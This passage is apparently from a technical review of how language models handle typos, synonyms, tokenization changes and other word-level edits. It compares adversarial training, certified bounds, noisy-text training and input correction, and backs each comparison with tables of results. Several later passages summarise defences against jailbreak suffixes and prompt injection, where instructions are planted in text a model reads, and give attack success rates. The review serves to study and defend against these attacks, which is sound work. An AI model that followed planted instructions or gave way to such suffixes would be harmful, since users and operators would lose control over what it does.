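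A better explanation is that these models rely too heavily on the rest of the wording. "Capital of Spain", a familiar function name or the opening of a famous riddle leads to a stored answer, and changing one word isn't enough to displace it. Two results support this. The more of a riddle a model could recite from memory, the worse it did on the altered version. And in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, every model did better when the simplified puzzle had a new setting, which removed the familiar wording. A model can therefore ignore one word because it relies too much on others, and reducing that reliance might make it more sensitive to changes of meaning. SAFER made its model less sensitive to them because it trained the model to ignore word changes without including any that mattered.

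### Which changes can a model safely ignore?

The answer depends on how reliably a change preserves the right answer. This ranking runs from the safest to the least safe.

| Change | Preserves the right answer | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokenization of the same text | always | none |
| Consistent renaming of bound variables | always, in formal settings | tasks where names carry information |
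| Typos | nearly always | edits that make another word, name or number |
| Synonyms | often | words with several senses |
| Dropped words | sometimes | negations, conditions, quantities |

A bound variable is a symbol whose name is arbitrary within a formula or program. Renaming it is safe only if every occurrence changes in the same way. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts this with choosing a new name independently at each occurrence, which breaks the link between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. Current models could still gain a good deal from becoming insensitive to consistent renaming. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), the two most robust models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept only 64% and 62% of their accuracy after such rewrites.

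Most typos produce strings that aren't words, so the reader can see that something is wrong. A word of n letters has 57n + 27 possible single errors, counting missing, extra or wrong characters and swapped neighbours, with 28 characters to choose from. For "not", that is 198 errors, including "now", "nor", "hot", "note" and "no". *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* reports that only 0.5% of the possible errors in a list of 369,546 words make another valid word. The expected share is higher in running text, because short words are common and easy to turn into other words. The researcher Peterson put it as high as 16%. Readers can detect many of these errors from the rest of the sentence, but not all.

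Names are especially vulnerable to one-letter errors. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compares two such errors from scanning. Readers easily repair "strategicallv", but when "AGFD" becomes "ACFD", the text names a different organization and nothing signals the mistake. In Vietnamese, replacing ấ with á can be harmless, as when it turns "being" into "worthy" in a sentence where readers can recover the original, but the same substitution turns the name of the folk-tale heroine Tấm into another name, Tám. Newer scanning systems may make this worse. In the cases where Nguyen and Zang could count real words, a general vision-language model's letter errors produced them far more often than chance, while an older kind of system's errors produced them at close to the chance rate.

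Whether two words are synonyms depends on context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) points out that "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that one attack program had replaced using a dictionary of synonyms. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in which the original word was used, and 75.4% matched another of its senses.

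Attack programs also tend to pick the cases where a replacement does change the meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), human raters judged that a synonym swap left the sentiment unchanged for 85% of ordinary sentences but only 71% of the sentences that a search had found to be vulnerable. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, had people label 5,581 texts that had fooled a classifier. The original label still held for about 81% of abusive comments but only about half of the texts expressing an opinion. One attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a review, and a classifier should change its verdict after that replacement. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, found that around 90% of the examples from existing attack programs changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. Some of the "failures" in robustness studies are therefore correct answers,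 and a defence that eliminates them makes the model worse.

The gap between typos and synonyms may be narrower when a program chooses the edits. In the study by Asthana and colleagues, some attacks misspelled words and others replaced them, but the share of labels that stayed the same ranged only from 61% to 74% across methods.

Dropping words is the least safe change because it can remove a word that matters to the meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a tool for generating altered text, accounts for this by keeping question words, negations and logical words when it deletes other common words.

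Here is the whole ranking applied to the sentence about the drug. The question is whether a child may take it.

| Change | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The drug is not safe for children | no |
| Different tokenization | "safe" read as s / afe | no |
| Renaming, if the sentence has a variable | "If x is a child, the drug is not safe for x", with y for x | no |
| Typo | The drug is not saef for children | no |
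| Typo that makes another word | The drug is now safe for children | yes |
| Synonym in the right sense | The medicine is not safe for children | no |
| Synonym in the wrong sense | The drug is not secure for children | unclear |
| Dropped "the" | Drug is not safe for children | no |
| Dropped "not" | The drug is safe for children | yes |

### Choosing what to train for

The exact invariances are the least risky to train for. Wolf and colleagues proved that varying a prompt's tokenization leaves the best possible predictions unchanged. Consistently renaming symbols is also safe when they are known to be interchangeable, as in the formulas that Işık and Li used.

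With typos, a sensible target is for the model to behave as it would on the correctly spelled text, unless the edit produces another plausible word, name or number. Suppose that writers mean "now" and "not" equally often in our sentence, and mistype "not" as "now" once in a thousand times. Then about 99.9% of writers who type "now" mean it, and a model trained to read it as "not" would nearly always be wrong. If a misreading would have serious consequences, the model could ask the writer which word they meant.

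For synonyms and dropped words, the training data also needs changes that should alter the answer. The fidelity score that Jones and colleagues used to limit the merging of words serves a similar purpose. The form of the training matters as well, as Yoon and colleagues found when they trained Gemma 3-12B to respect negation. Their method starts from the scores the model gives to possible answers and exaggerates the shift that the negation already causes:

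target = original scores + β · (negated scores − original scores).

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris scores 4 without "not", while Madrid scores 8 and Paris scores 6 with it. At β = 2, the target scores are 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris, so Paris overtakes Madrid. The method picks the smallest β that puts another answer ahead by a set margin, which is larger when the model was more confident of the original answer. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions.

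Training on one set of questions raised the rate at which the model changed its answer under negation from 58% to 97% on similar questions, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. Its average score on general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers produced almost the same rates, but largely by teaching the model a few stock replies. When the right answer to the original question was also the model's most common reply under negation, this fine-tuning made the model even more likely to repeat that answer after the question was negated.

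Robustness tests also need both edits that preserve the correct answer and edits that change it, because only the second kind will expose a model that fails to change its answer when it should.

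## How does adversarial training compare?

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs changed to raise its loss. It keeps the same tokenizer and form of input. The model may still depend on exact words afterwards, as long as no permitted change leads it to a wrong answer.

### The objective

The goal is to find the model weights θ that solve

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ] }.

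Here x is a training text, y is its right answer, and B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. L is the loss of the model f_θ on one version. The inner maximum selects the version with the highest loss, and the outer minimum means adjusting the weights to lower the average of these losses over the training texts. If B(x) contains only x, this is ordinary training.

Finding the maximum loss over all altered versions of a text takes the most computation. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that if each of N words has M possible substitutes, a text has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. Twenty words with eight substitutes each give about 10¹⁹ versions. The version with the highest loss also changes whenever the model's weights do, so developers have to approximate it.

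### Training on substituted words

The most direct approximation is to run an attack program on the training texts. Yoo and Qi made this practical with A2T, the method that gave BERT some protection from synonym swaps without making it more likely to keep its prediction when an edit changes the correct answer. An earlier attack program, TextFooler, finds the most influential words by rerunning the model with each word deleted. A2T instead uses the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. It also uses a smaller model to check that the meaning is preserved. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. To save more time, A2T attacks only a fifth of the training texts in each round.

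This training cut the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70%. It also gave some protection against a variant that takes its replacements from BERT instead of a list of similar words. On 1,000 altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT, the adversarially trained BERT was right more than 70% of the time for two collections of reviews. That figure overstates the model's robustness, because the altered texts were designed to exploit weaknesses in the ordinary BERT, whereas a real attacker would look for weaknesses in the new one.

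Adversarial training that replaced words with similar ones could raise accuracy on clean input, while training with BERT's replacements tended to lower it. BERT's replacements fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some of the training examples probably had the wrong label.

### Moving the embeddings instead of the words

A program can also skip the text and change the embeddings directly. It adds a small vector to each one, and together these additions form δ, whose size may not exceed a limit ε. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, do this in four steps:

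1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Run the model forwards and back, which gives the gradient of the loss for both the embeddings and the weights.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the weights once, using the average of the weight gradients collected on the way.

The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), trains only on the final δ and makes no use of the earlier weight gradients.

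A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens fills only 32,000 points in the embedding space. The point halfway between "apple" and "pear" doesn't correspond to any token, so nobody can type it. Searching for adversarial inputs takes much less compute when such points are allowed, because the loss changes smoothly between them and the gradient gives the direction that increases it. The developer also doesn't need a list of synonyms or a grammar check.

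The drawback is that the model trains on inputs it will never receive and may not train on some that it will. Zhu and colleagues' adversary is strictly stronger than one limited to text, as they claim, only if ε is large enough to reach the embeddings of the replacement words. Moving embeddings also can't change how many there are, so no choice of δ can reproduce a typo like "applle", which turns one token into three (app / l / le).

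*FreeLB* was designed to improve accuracy on clean text, and it raised BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that the method needed much larger perturbations to resist attacks. When they removed the limit on δ and took thirty steps, BERT's accuracy at sorting news reports under TextFooler rose to 51.5%, from 31.6% with the original method. Each step requires another pass through the model, so training would take roughly thirty times as much computation as usual. Taking more than thirty steps lowered accuracy, perhaps because the altered embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

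### Later versions for large language models

With chatbots, the usual aim is to make refusals hold under attack. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the loss as

−α · average of log [ p(safe answer | E(x) + δ*) / p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ*) ] − average of log p(y | x).

The first average covers harmful requests. E(x) is the request's embeddings, and δ* is the permitted change that most raises the probability of the harmful answer. The second average covers ordinary requests and keeps the model useful, and α sets the balance between the two averages. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2024 method of this kind made models considerably more robust to text attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation than searching through text.

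A proof by Fu and Wang suggests why training on inputs that nobody can type helps against attacks that people do type. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error under attack. This limit falls as the perturbations in training get larger. It also depends on how strongly the embedding table stretches different directions, and is lowest when no direction is stretched very much or very little. In tests with six models and six attacks, adding a penalty for uneven stretching gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. However, the proof uses continuous numbers as inputs instead of words from a fixed list, so it explains the transfer to text only by analogy.

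That transfer can also fail. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. Six ways of perturbing Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings during training left attack success rates between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text examples. The researchers therefore used text attacks in their remaining experiments, partly because real attackers supply text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a method that adds some text attacks to the embedding perturbations and takes about as long to run.

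### Certified training by interval bounds

A search for the worst version of an input can miss it. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating an upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions and training the model to lower that limit.

Suppose "best" may become "better" or "finest", and the first numbers in the three word vectors are 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0. Whichever word the attacker picks, the first number lies between 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose also that a number from another word lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the next layer computes 2a − b from the two. The result must lie between 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0 and 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit u on the loss, and training minimizes

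(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · u,

where κ sets the weight of the guarantee. The intervals also admit combinations of numbers that belong to no word. Here this can only make u too high, so it may hide a real guarantee but can't create a false one.

On film reviews, a small convolutional network trained in this way was 75.0% accurate under a search attack, and the calculation guaranteed 74.2%. Training on four randomly altered versions of each review gave 35.2% accuracy under attack, with a guaranteed accuracy near zero. However, the first method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training on random alterations did nearly as well under attack, at 70.8% compared with 75.0%. The attacker could alter only one short sentence in that task, so random sampling covered more of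 the possible alterations.

Jia and colleagues also considered giving all neighbouring words the same embedding, which would have given a guarantee without special training. But neighbours of neighbours would then share an embedding too, and this put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Interval training avoids this because each word keeps its own set of substitutes.

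Interval bounds have not worked well for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they give no usable guarantee for BERT, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. Interval bounds also assume a fixed number of inputs, so they can't cover inserted or deleted characters.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, handle insertions and deletions by limiting how far one character edit can move the model's scores. If the right answer leads by 2.5 and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, no two edits can change the answer. This check takes a single run of the model. On sorting news reports into four topics, again with convolutional networks, the method guaranteed 38.8% accuracy against any one edit and 13.9% against any two. Jones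 and colleagues' typo encoding guaranteed 71.3% accuracy on other tasks with a typo in every word, but its guarantee doesn't cover changes to a word's first or last letter.

### Training on random noise

Training on randomly misspelled text takes much less compute, because it replaces the maximum in the objective with an average. This can leave rare weaknesses for an attacker to find, but average performance is what matters for ordinary typos.

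Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, did this with five language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They left half the documents clean and added typos to the rest, at a rate that varied from document to document. The typos inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters. The model being trained reads the noisy text and learns to match the probabilities that the original model gives on the clean text:

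loss = − Σⱼ Σᵥ P_original(v | clean text before j) · log P_trained(v | noisy text before j).

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and the sum over j covers only correctly spelled words, so the model never learns to produce typos. This is consistency training with misspellings in place of varied tokenizations. The training used about 64 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses, and changed only a small set of added weights.

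Kojima and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training, each using the same amount of text. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent at sorting news reports. The third and fourth columns show accuracy when half the words were misspelled, and the last column shows accuracy on text with spelling mistakes that people had made.

| Extra training | Clean | Kinds of typo used in training | Other kinds | Real mistakes |
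|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Predict clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Predict clean text, tokenization varied | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Predict noisy text | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Match the original model | 83.8 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Matching the original model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the kinds of typo used in training and more than half of the accuracy lost to other kinds. Scores on standard benchmarks without noise hardly changed. Larger models generally gained less because they had lost less.

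Varied tokenizations do far worse in the third row, but the comparison is unfair to them. Even training on clean text lowered performance by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to small batches. The model also had to predict the varied tokenizations as well as take them as input, and Wolf and colleagues showed that predicting them adds a loss no model can remove. Nobody seems to have compared noisy text with varied tokenizations used only as input.

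Tao and colleagues also continued training language models on noisy text. They measured how much character noise changed the next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, the training reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on word noise also reduced it to 0.17, although that test included fewer models. By contrast, training a sentence-embedding model on character noise helped only with character noise.

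They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on specific tasks, with and without character noise in the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent at four rates of character noise.

| Model and task | Training | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, film reviews | clean | 91 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| 7B, film reviews | noisy | 91 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| 7B, news topics | clean | 76 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
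| 7B, news topics | noisy | 72 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | clean | 90 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | noisy | 87 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| 1.5B, news topics | clean | 67 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
| 1.5B, news topics | noisy | 68 | 69 | 67 | 59 |

The first pair of rows shows the best result, with gains of 5, 6 and 19 points and no loss on clean text. Clean accuracy fell by three or four points in two of the four cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged throughout. In those two cases, the noisy training helped only at the highest noise rate, which is far above the error rate in most people's typing.

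Training on noise can also make a model much less accurate. In another experiment by the same researchers, fine-tuning a finished model on character noise seemed to make it more robust, but its accuracy on actual tasks fell to almost zero. A learning rate ten times lower prevented this collapse but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews.

When noisy training does work, it can matter more than the choice between bytes and tokens, as Bao and colleagues found.

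### Defences tested under the same rules

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the attacks differ. Li and colleagues tested a dozen defences on BERT under the same rules. Attacks could change at most 30% of the words in a news report and 10% in a film review, and could query the model only a limited number of times. Defences had to use a different synonym list from the attacks. When a defence combined the results from several copies of a text, the researchers averaged the scores instead of taking a vote, which removed the advantage voting gives against these attacks.

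| Defence | News, clean | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, clean | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on attacked text | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB without the limit | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
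| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Hidden words (RanMASK) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

Embedding perturbation without the limit had the highest clean accuracy and did best in three of the four attack columns, while RanMASK did best in the fourth. On film reviews, SAFER came within six points of the leader against TextFooler and within two against BERT-Attack. Adversarial training therefore had an inconsistent advantage over the methods that reduce lexical reliance, and its best version took a lot of computation to train.

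Li and colleagues also measured how much it helps a defense to have the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER's accuracy on news reports under TextFooler was 46.6% with the attacker's list and 31.8% with a different one. For two methods that train on the region between a word and its synonyms, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 28.7% and from 39.0% to 28.2%. In all three cases, more than half of the improvement over plain BERT disappeared without the attacker's list, even though the two lists overlapped considerably.

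Perturbing embeddings did less well in a later benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), which used six text datasets and four encoders. The table shows RoBERTa's results on sentences from film reviews, with training time relative to ordinary training.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
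| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT, another embedding method | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |

The embedding methods barely helped against TextFooler. They took only five steps in these tests, and Wang and Lin ran the attacks at their default settings instead of using the earlier benchmark's rules. Wang and Lin also did not test the version of FreeLB that performed best in 2021.

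Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by ten during training, before turning them into probabilities. It did far better, although it isn't designed to reduce lexical reliance or find bad inputs. As with voting, some of this gain may be illusory, because the training alters the confidence scores that guide attack programs. But on questions about everyday social situations, its accuracy under attack was only 59.2%, compared with 62.3% for TAVAT and 58.0% with no defence.

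*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) directly compares adversarial training with methods that hide or delete words. It tests detectors of machine-written text against 16 kinds of alteration and attack. The table shows the share of attempts that fooled the detector under two of them, a mixture of edits and the A2T attack.

| Defence | Mixed edits | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 45.5% |
| One form of data augmentation | 4.6% | 37.5% |
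| RanMASK, hidden words | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| CERT-ED, deleted words | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| TAVAT, perturbed embeddings | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| The study's own adversarial training | 8.9% | 5.1% |

Data augmentation almost eliminated one weakness but left most of the other. Hiding or deleting words substantially reduced both, while perturbing embeddings made both worse. Training the detector against a program that generates altered texts gave the best overall result, so adversarial training can still work best when the altered inputs are real text.

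### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must know | Effect on unfamiliar changes | Clean accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked text | likely replacements | some protection | about the same | an attack on many training texts |
| Perturbed embeddings | nothing about the wording | ranges from large gains to losses | same or slightly higher for classifiers | 2 to 10 times the training, or more |
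| Interval bounds | every permitted replacement | no guarantee | 4 to 8 points lower | 2 to 4 times the training |
| Random typos | roughly what the noise looks like | some protection against other typos | same, or a few points lower | a short period of extra training |
| Varied tokenizations | nothing about the wording | uneven gains on misspellings | depends on what the model must predict | a short period of extra training |
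| Merged words | likely synonyms or typos | none outside the merged groups | about 2 to 10 points lower on average | building the groups |
| Hidden words | how many words may change | covers any replacement within that number | from slightly higher to 9 points lower | many runs for every input |

Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, and the finished model runs at normal speed. Hiding words requires the model to process many copies of every text for as long as it is in use (a hundred per news report in the benchmark by Li and colleagues), which would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

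Methods that reduce reliance on particular tokens overlap with data augmentation and adversarial training. Varying the tokenization and replacing words with random synonyms both reduce this reliance, and both are forms of data augmentation. The consistency training that Wolf and colleagues used is also a mild form of adversarial training, because it samples random tokenizations and keeps only those that change the model's behaviour most.

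Training data can include adversarial examples without the developer intending it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a collection for training detectors of machine-written text that contains twelve attacked variants of each human article. A detector trained on the raw collection learns from those attacks. Normalizing the text first turns the variants into duplicates, so the detector is no longer trained on the attacks.

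## How does cleaning the input first compare?

Input preprocessing changes the text instead of the model. If a program corrects "applle" to "apple" before the tokenizer runs, the model receives the usual token for "apple", so the correction works even if the model relies heavily on that token. According to Tao and colleagues, spelling correction and text normalization are still the main defences against noise in deployed systems. They need no retraining, so they also work with commercial models whose weights a developer can't change. Cleaning helps most with spelling errors, because one wrong character usually disrupts more tokens than one missing word.

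### A word recognizer in front of the classifier

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) introduced an early defence of this kind. A small network predicts the intended word at each position in a misspelled sentence, and the corrected sentence goes to a separately trained classifier. The network represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It trains on ordinary text with typos added, so it needs no labelled data, and one recognizer can serve several classifiers.

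The recognizer's vocabulary has only 10,000 words, and it marks everything else as unknown. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for unknown words:

- **Pass-through** leaves the word as the writer typed it.
- **Background** uses a second recognizer, which knows 78,000 words.
- **Neutral** replaces the word with "a", which carries no opinion.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews. The attacker could change one or two inner letters per sentence. The first column of figures shows how many words per 100 each corrector got wrong when most words contained a typo.

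| System | Wrong words per 100 | Clean | One-letter attack | Two-letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Standard spellchecker | 11.2 | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, background | 6.9 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral | 10.6 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

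Adversarial training barely helped, because what the classifier learned from misspellings of some words didn't carry over to others. The recognizer is trained directly to restore misspelled words.

The most accurate recognizer was not the most robust. The background version made a third fewer mistakes than the neutral version but did slightly worse under attack. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

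sensitivity = different inputs that reach the classifier / misspellings tried.

For a classifier like BERT, sensitivity was 30% with pass-through, 15% with the background recognizer and 11% with the neutral word. An attacker who tries 100 misspellings can therefore make the classifier receive about 30 different inputs with pass-through but about 11 with the neutral word, and so has fewer chances of finding a harmful one. Jones and colleagues extended this idea by giving similar spellings a shared code, which was much more robust than a typo corrector when every word could contain a typo.

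The neutral word can also remove information. On a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it replaced some correctly spelled names, which lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and reached 84.5% under the one-letter attack, compared with 60.0% for BERT alone.

### Correction by language models

A language model can now correct the input. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged the instructions for three classification tasks, producing text such as "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text". They used a few worked examples to prompt Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 to repair the instructions before following them.

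Misspelled instructions lowered accuracy by a relative 7.7%, and having the models correct the instructions first reduced that loss to 1.6%. When similar words replaced the original ones, this self-correction only reduced the loss from 17.4% to 13.0%. A correctly spelled substitute may not stand out as an error the way a misspelling does. Fine-tuning the models to correct instructions, and letting them repeat the correction up to five times, reduced the loss from word substitutions to 7.2%.

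Agrawal and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the text, by training it to have similar internal vectors for damaged and clean instructions. This left losses of 5.3% with misspellings and 11.3% with replaced words, so simple self-correction was better for misspellings and slightly worse for replaced words. Another way of cleaning the text, replacing important words with whatever made the instruction most predictable, increased both losses.

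Instructions are easy to correct because they are short and their content is mostly familiar. Zhu and colleagues tested correction on whole questions and had much less success. They gave Llama-3.1-8B school maths problems and yes-or-no questions about a passage, with errors in a tenth of the words. They report how much of the lost accuracy each treatment recovered, and the accuracies below are calculated from those figures.

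| Treatment | Passage, wrong keys | Passage, swapped letters | Maths, wrong keys | Maths, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 65% | 67% |
| Spellchecker | 76% | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Warning that the text contains errors | 58% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| The model repairs the text itself | 13% | 11% | 73% | 67% |
| Clean text, for comparison | 83% | 83% | 81% | 81% |

With 100 questions per condition, the spellchecker's gains and losses could all be due to chance, but the collapse on passages is too large for that. The model rewrote details that the questions depended on, and accuracy fell below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so many of its outputs were presumably no longer usable answers. Rewriting with a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, avoided this collapse. In a separate test, the larger model fully repaired the passages with wrong keys, but left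 accuracy on both kinds of maths problem unchanged at just under 50%, compared with 69% on clean text.

Cleaning the input is difficult because the corrector has to work out which word the writer meant. When Zhu and colleagues gave four models the correct tokens for the damaged words, the models regained all the accuracy they had lost. They also built a corrector that flagged rare, surprising or fragmented words. It detected errors well but restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time, and it did not significantly improve accuracy for any combination of model and task. A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo because it removes the fragments that mark a word as misspelled. Mistyped numbers don't produce these signs of an error.

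Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in Korean. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so pressing a wrong key often turns one valid syllable into another. They ran a Korean grammar corrector on mistyped exam questions before four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters answered them. Accuracy changed by −2.2 to +0.5 points, depending on the model and the kind of typo. In one badly damaged question, the corrector dropped the word "accounting" from "accounting information", which changed the subject. On maths problems, the corrector produced empty or endlessly repeating text, even when the problem had no typos.

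Step-by-step reasoning helped these models more than correction did, raising accuracy on questions with mistyped letters by 1.1 to 6.4 points. It also raised accuracy on clean questions by 2.5 to 7.6 points, so the gain doesn't show that reasoning repairs typos. But it does suggest using typo detection to decide when to reason, which could save computation. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier to recognize typos from a model's internal vectors, and switched reasoning on only when the classifier found some. This kept much of the benefit on mistyped questions for most of the models while shortening the output by about 37%.

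### Delay and wrong corrections

A corrector runs on every input, including the many that need no correction. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (Garg, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences for a music service at Amazon.

| Corrector | Exactly right, all queries | Correct queries left unchanged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, without special training | 48% | 53% | about 800 ms |
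| Small dedicated model | 41% | 88% | under 4 ms |

Claude Haiku got more queries exactly right but changed nearly half of those that were already correct, sometimes by expanding a short query into a band's name. Its results imply that it fixed about 46% of the misspelled queries. If one query in ten contained a mistake, it would fix about 46 of every 1,000 queries and alter about 420 correct ones. Music titles are an unusually hard case because they consist largely of names and offer little context.

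The small model is designed to avoid unnecessary changes. Its training data included many correct titles that it had to leave alone, and it returns a query unchanged when its confidence is low. Garg and colleagues also keep a list of popular queries with verified corrections, which protects those queries from the model's mistakes.

Spellcheckers can also mistake new technical terms for errors. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that they often flag "agentic". In code, correcting a mistyped variable name can hide the bug that the model was asked to find.

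One response is to correct as little as possible. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Before the assistant searches its documents, a small language model fixes the spelling of each query and replaces pronouns with what they refer to. The developers also tried adding a hypothetical answer to queries. This found more of the relevant documents but often introduced invented details, so they did not deploy it. They also keep a stronger rewriting option off by default.

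Training a model on noisy text adds no delay when the model is used. The model still receives what the user typed, so it can use the whole context to infer whether an odd word is a mistake.

### Normalizing characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate entries for the plain, bold, circled and extra-wide forms of the same letter. People can read a word in any of these styles, but the tokenizer receives different characters for each one. A standard procedure called NFKC replaces these variants with the plain form.

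Of the fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, the one with XGLM's tokenizer benefited most from this step. Its relative drop in accuracy on text with styled characters was 0.11, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for the other thirteen. The benefit was mostly confined to styled text. Over all kinds of change, the model's average drop was 0.22, slightly better than the average of 0.24 for all fourteen. If it had lost as much on styled text as the others, its average would have been about 0.26, among the worst of the fourteen.

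Normalization is fast and predictable, but it discards the original characters. A model with XGLM's tokenizer can neither read nor output the styled forms. The style sometimes carries meaning, as in 5², which NFKC turns into 52. NFKC also doesn't change the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a", because Unicode treats the two as different letters. Catching that substitution requires a separate list of look-alikes, and applying it could damage genuine Russian text.

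### Paraphrasing, random tokenization and filtering

Correction and normalization try to recover the original text. Against deliberate attacks, a developer can instead paraphrase the prompt, split it into tokens differently or reject it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested all three against an attack that adds machine-generated text to harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two chatbots of the time.

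| Treatment | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Cost on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 96% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | flags roughly one in ten |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 5% | 33% | answers about 10% to 15% worse |
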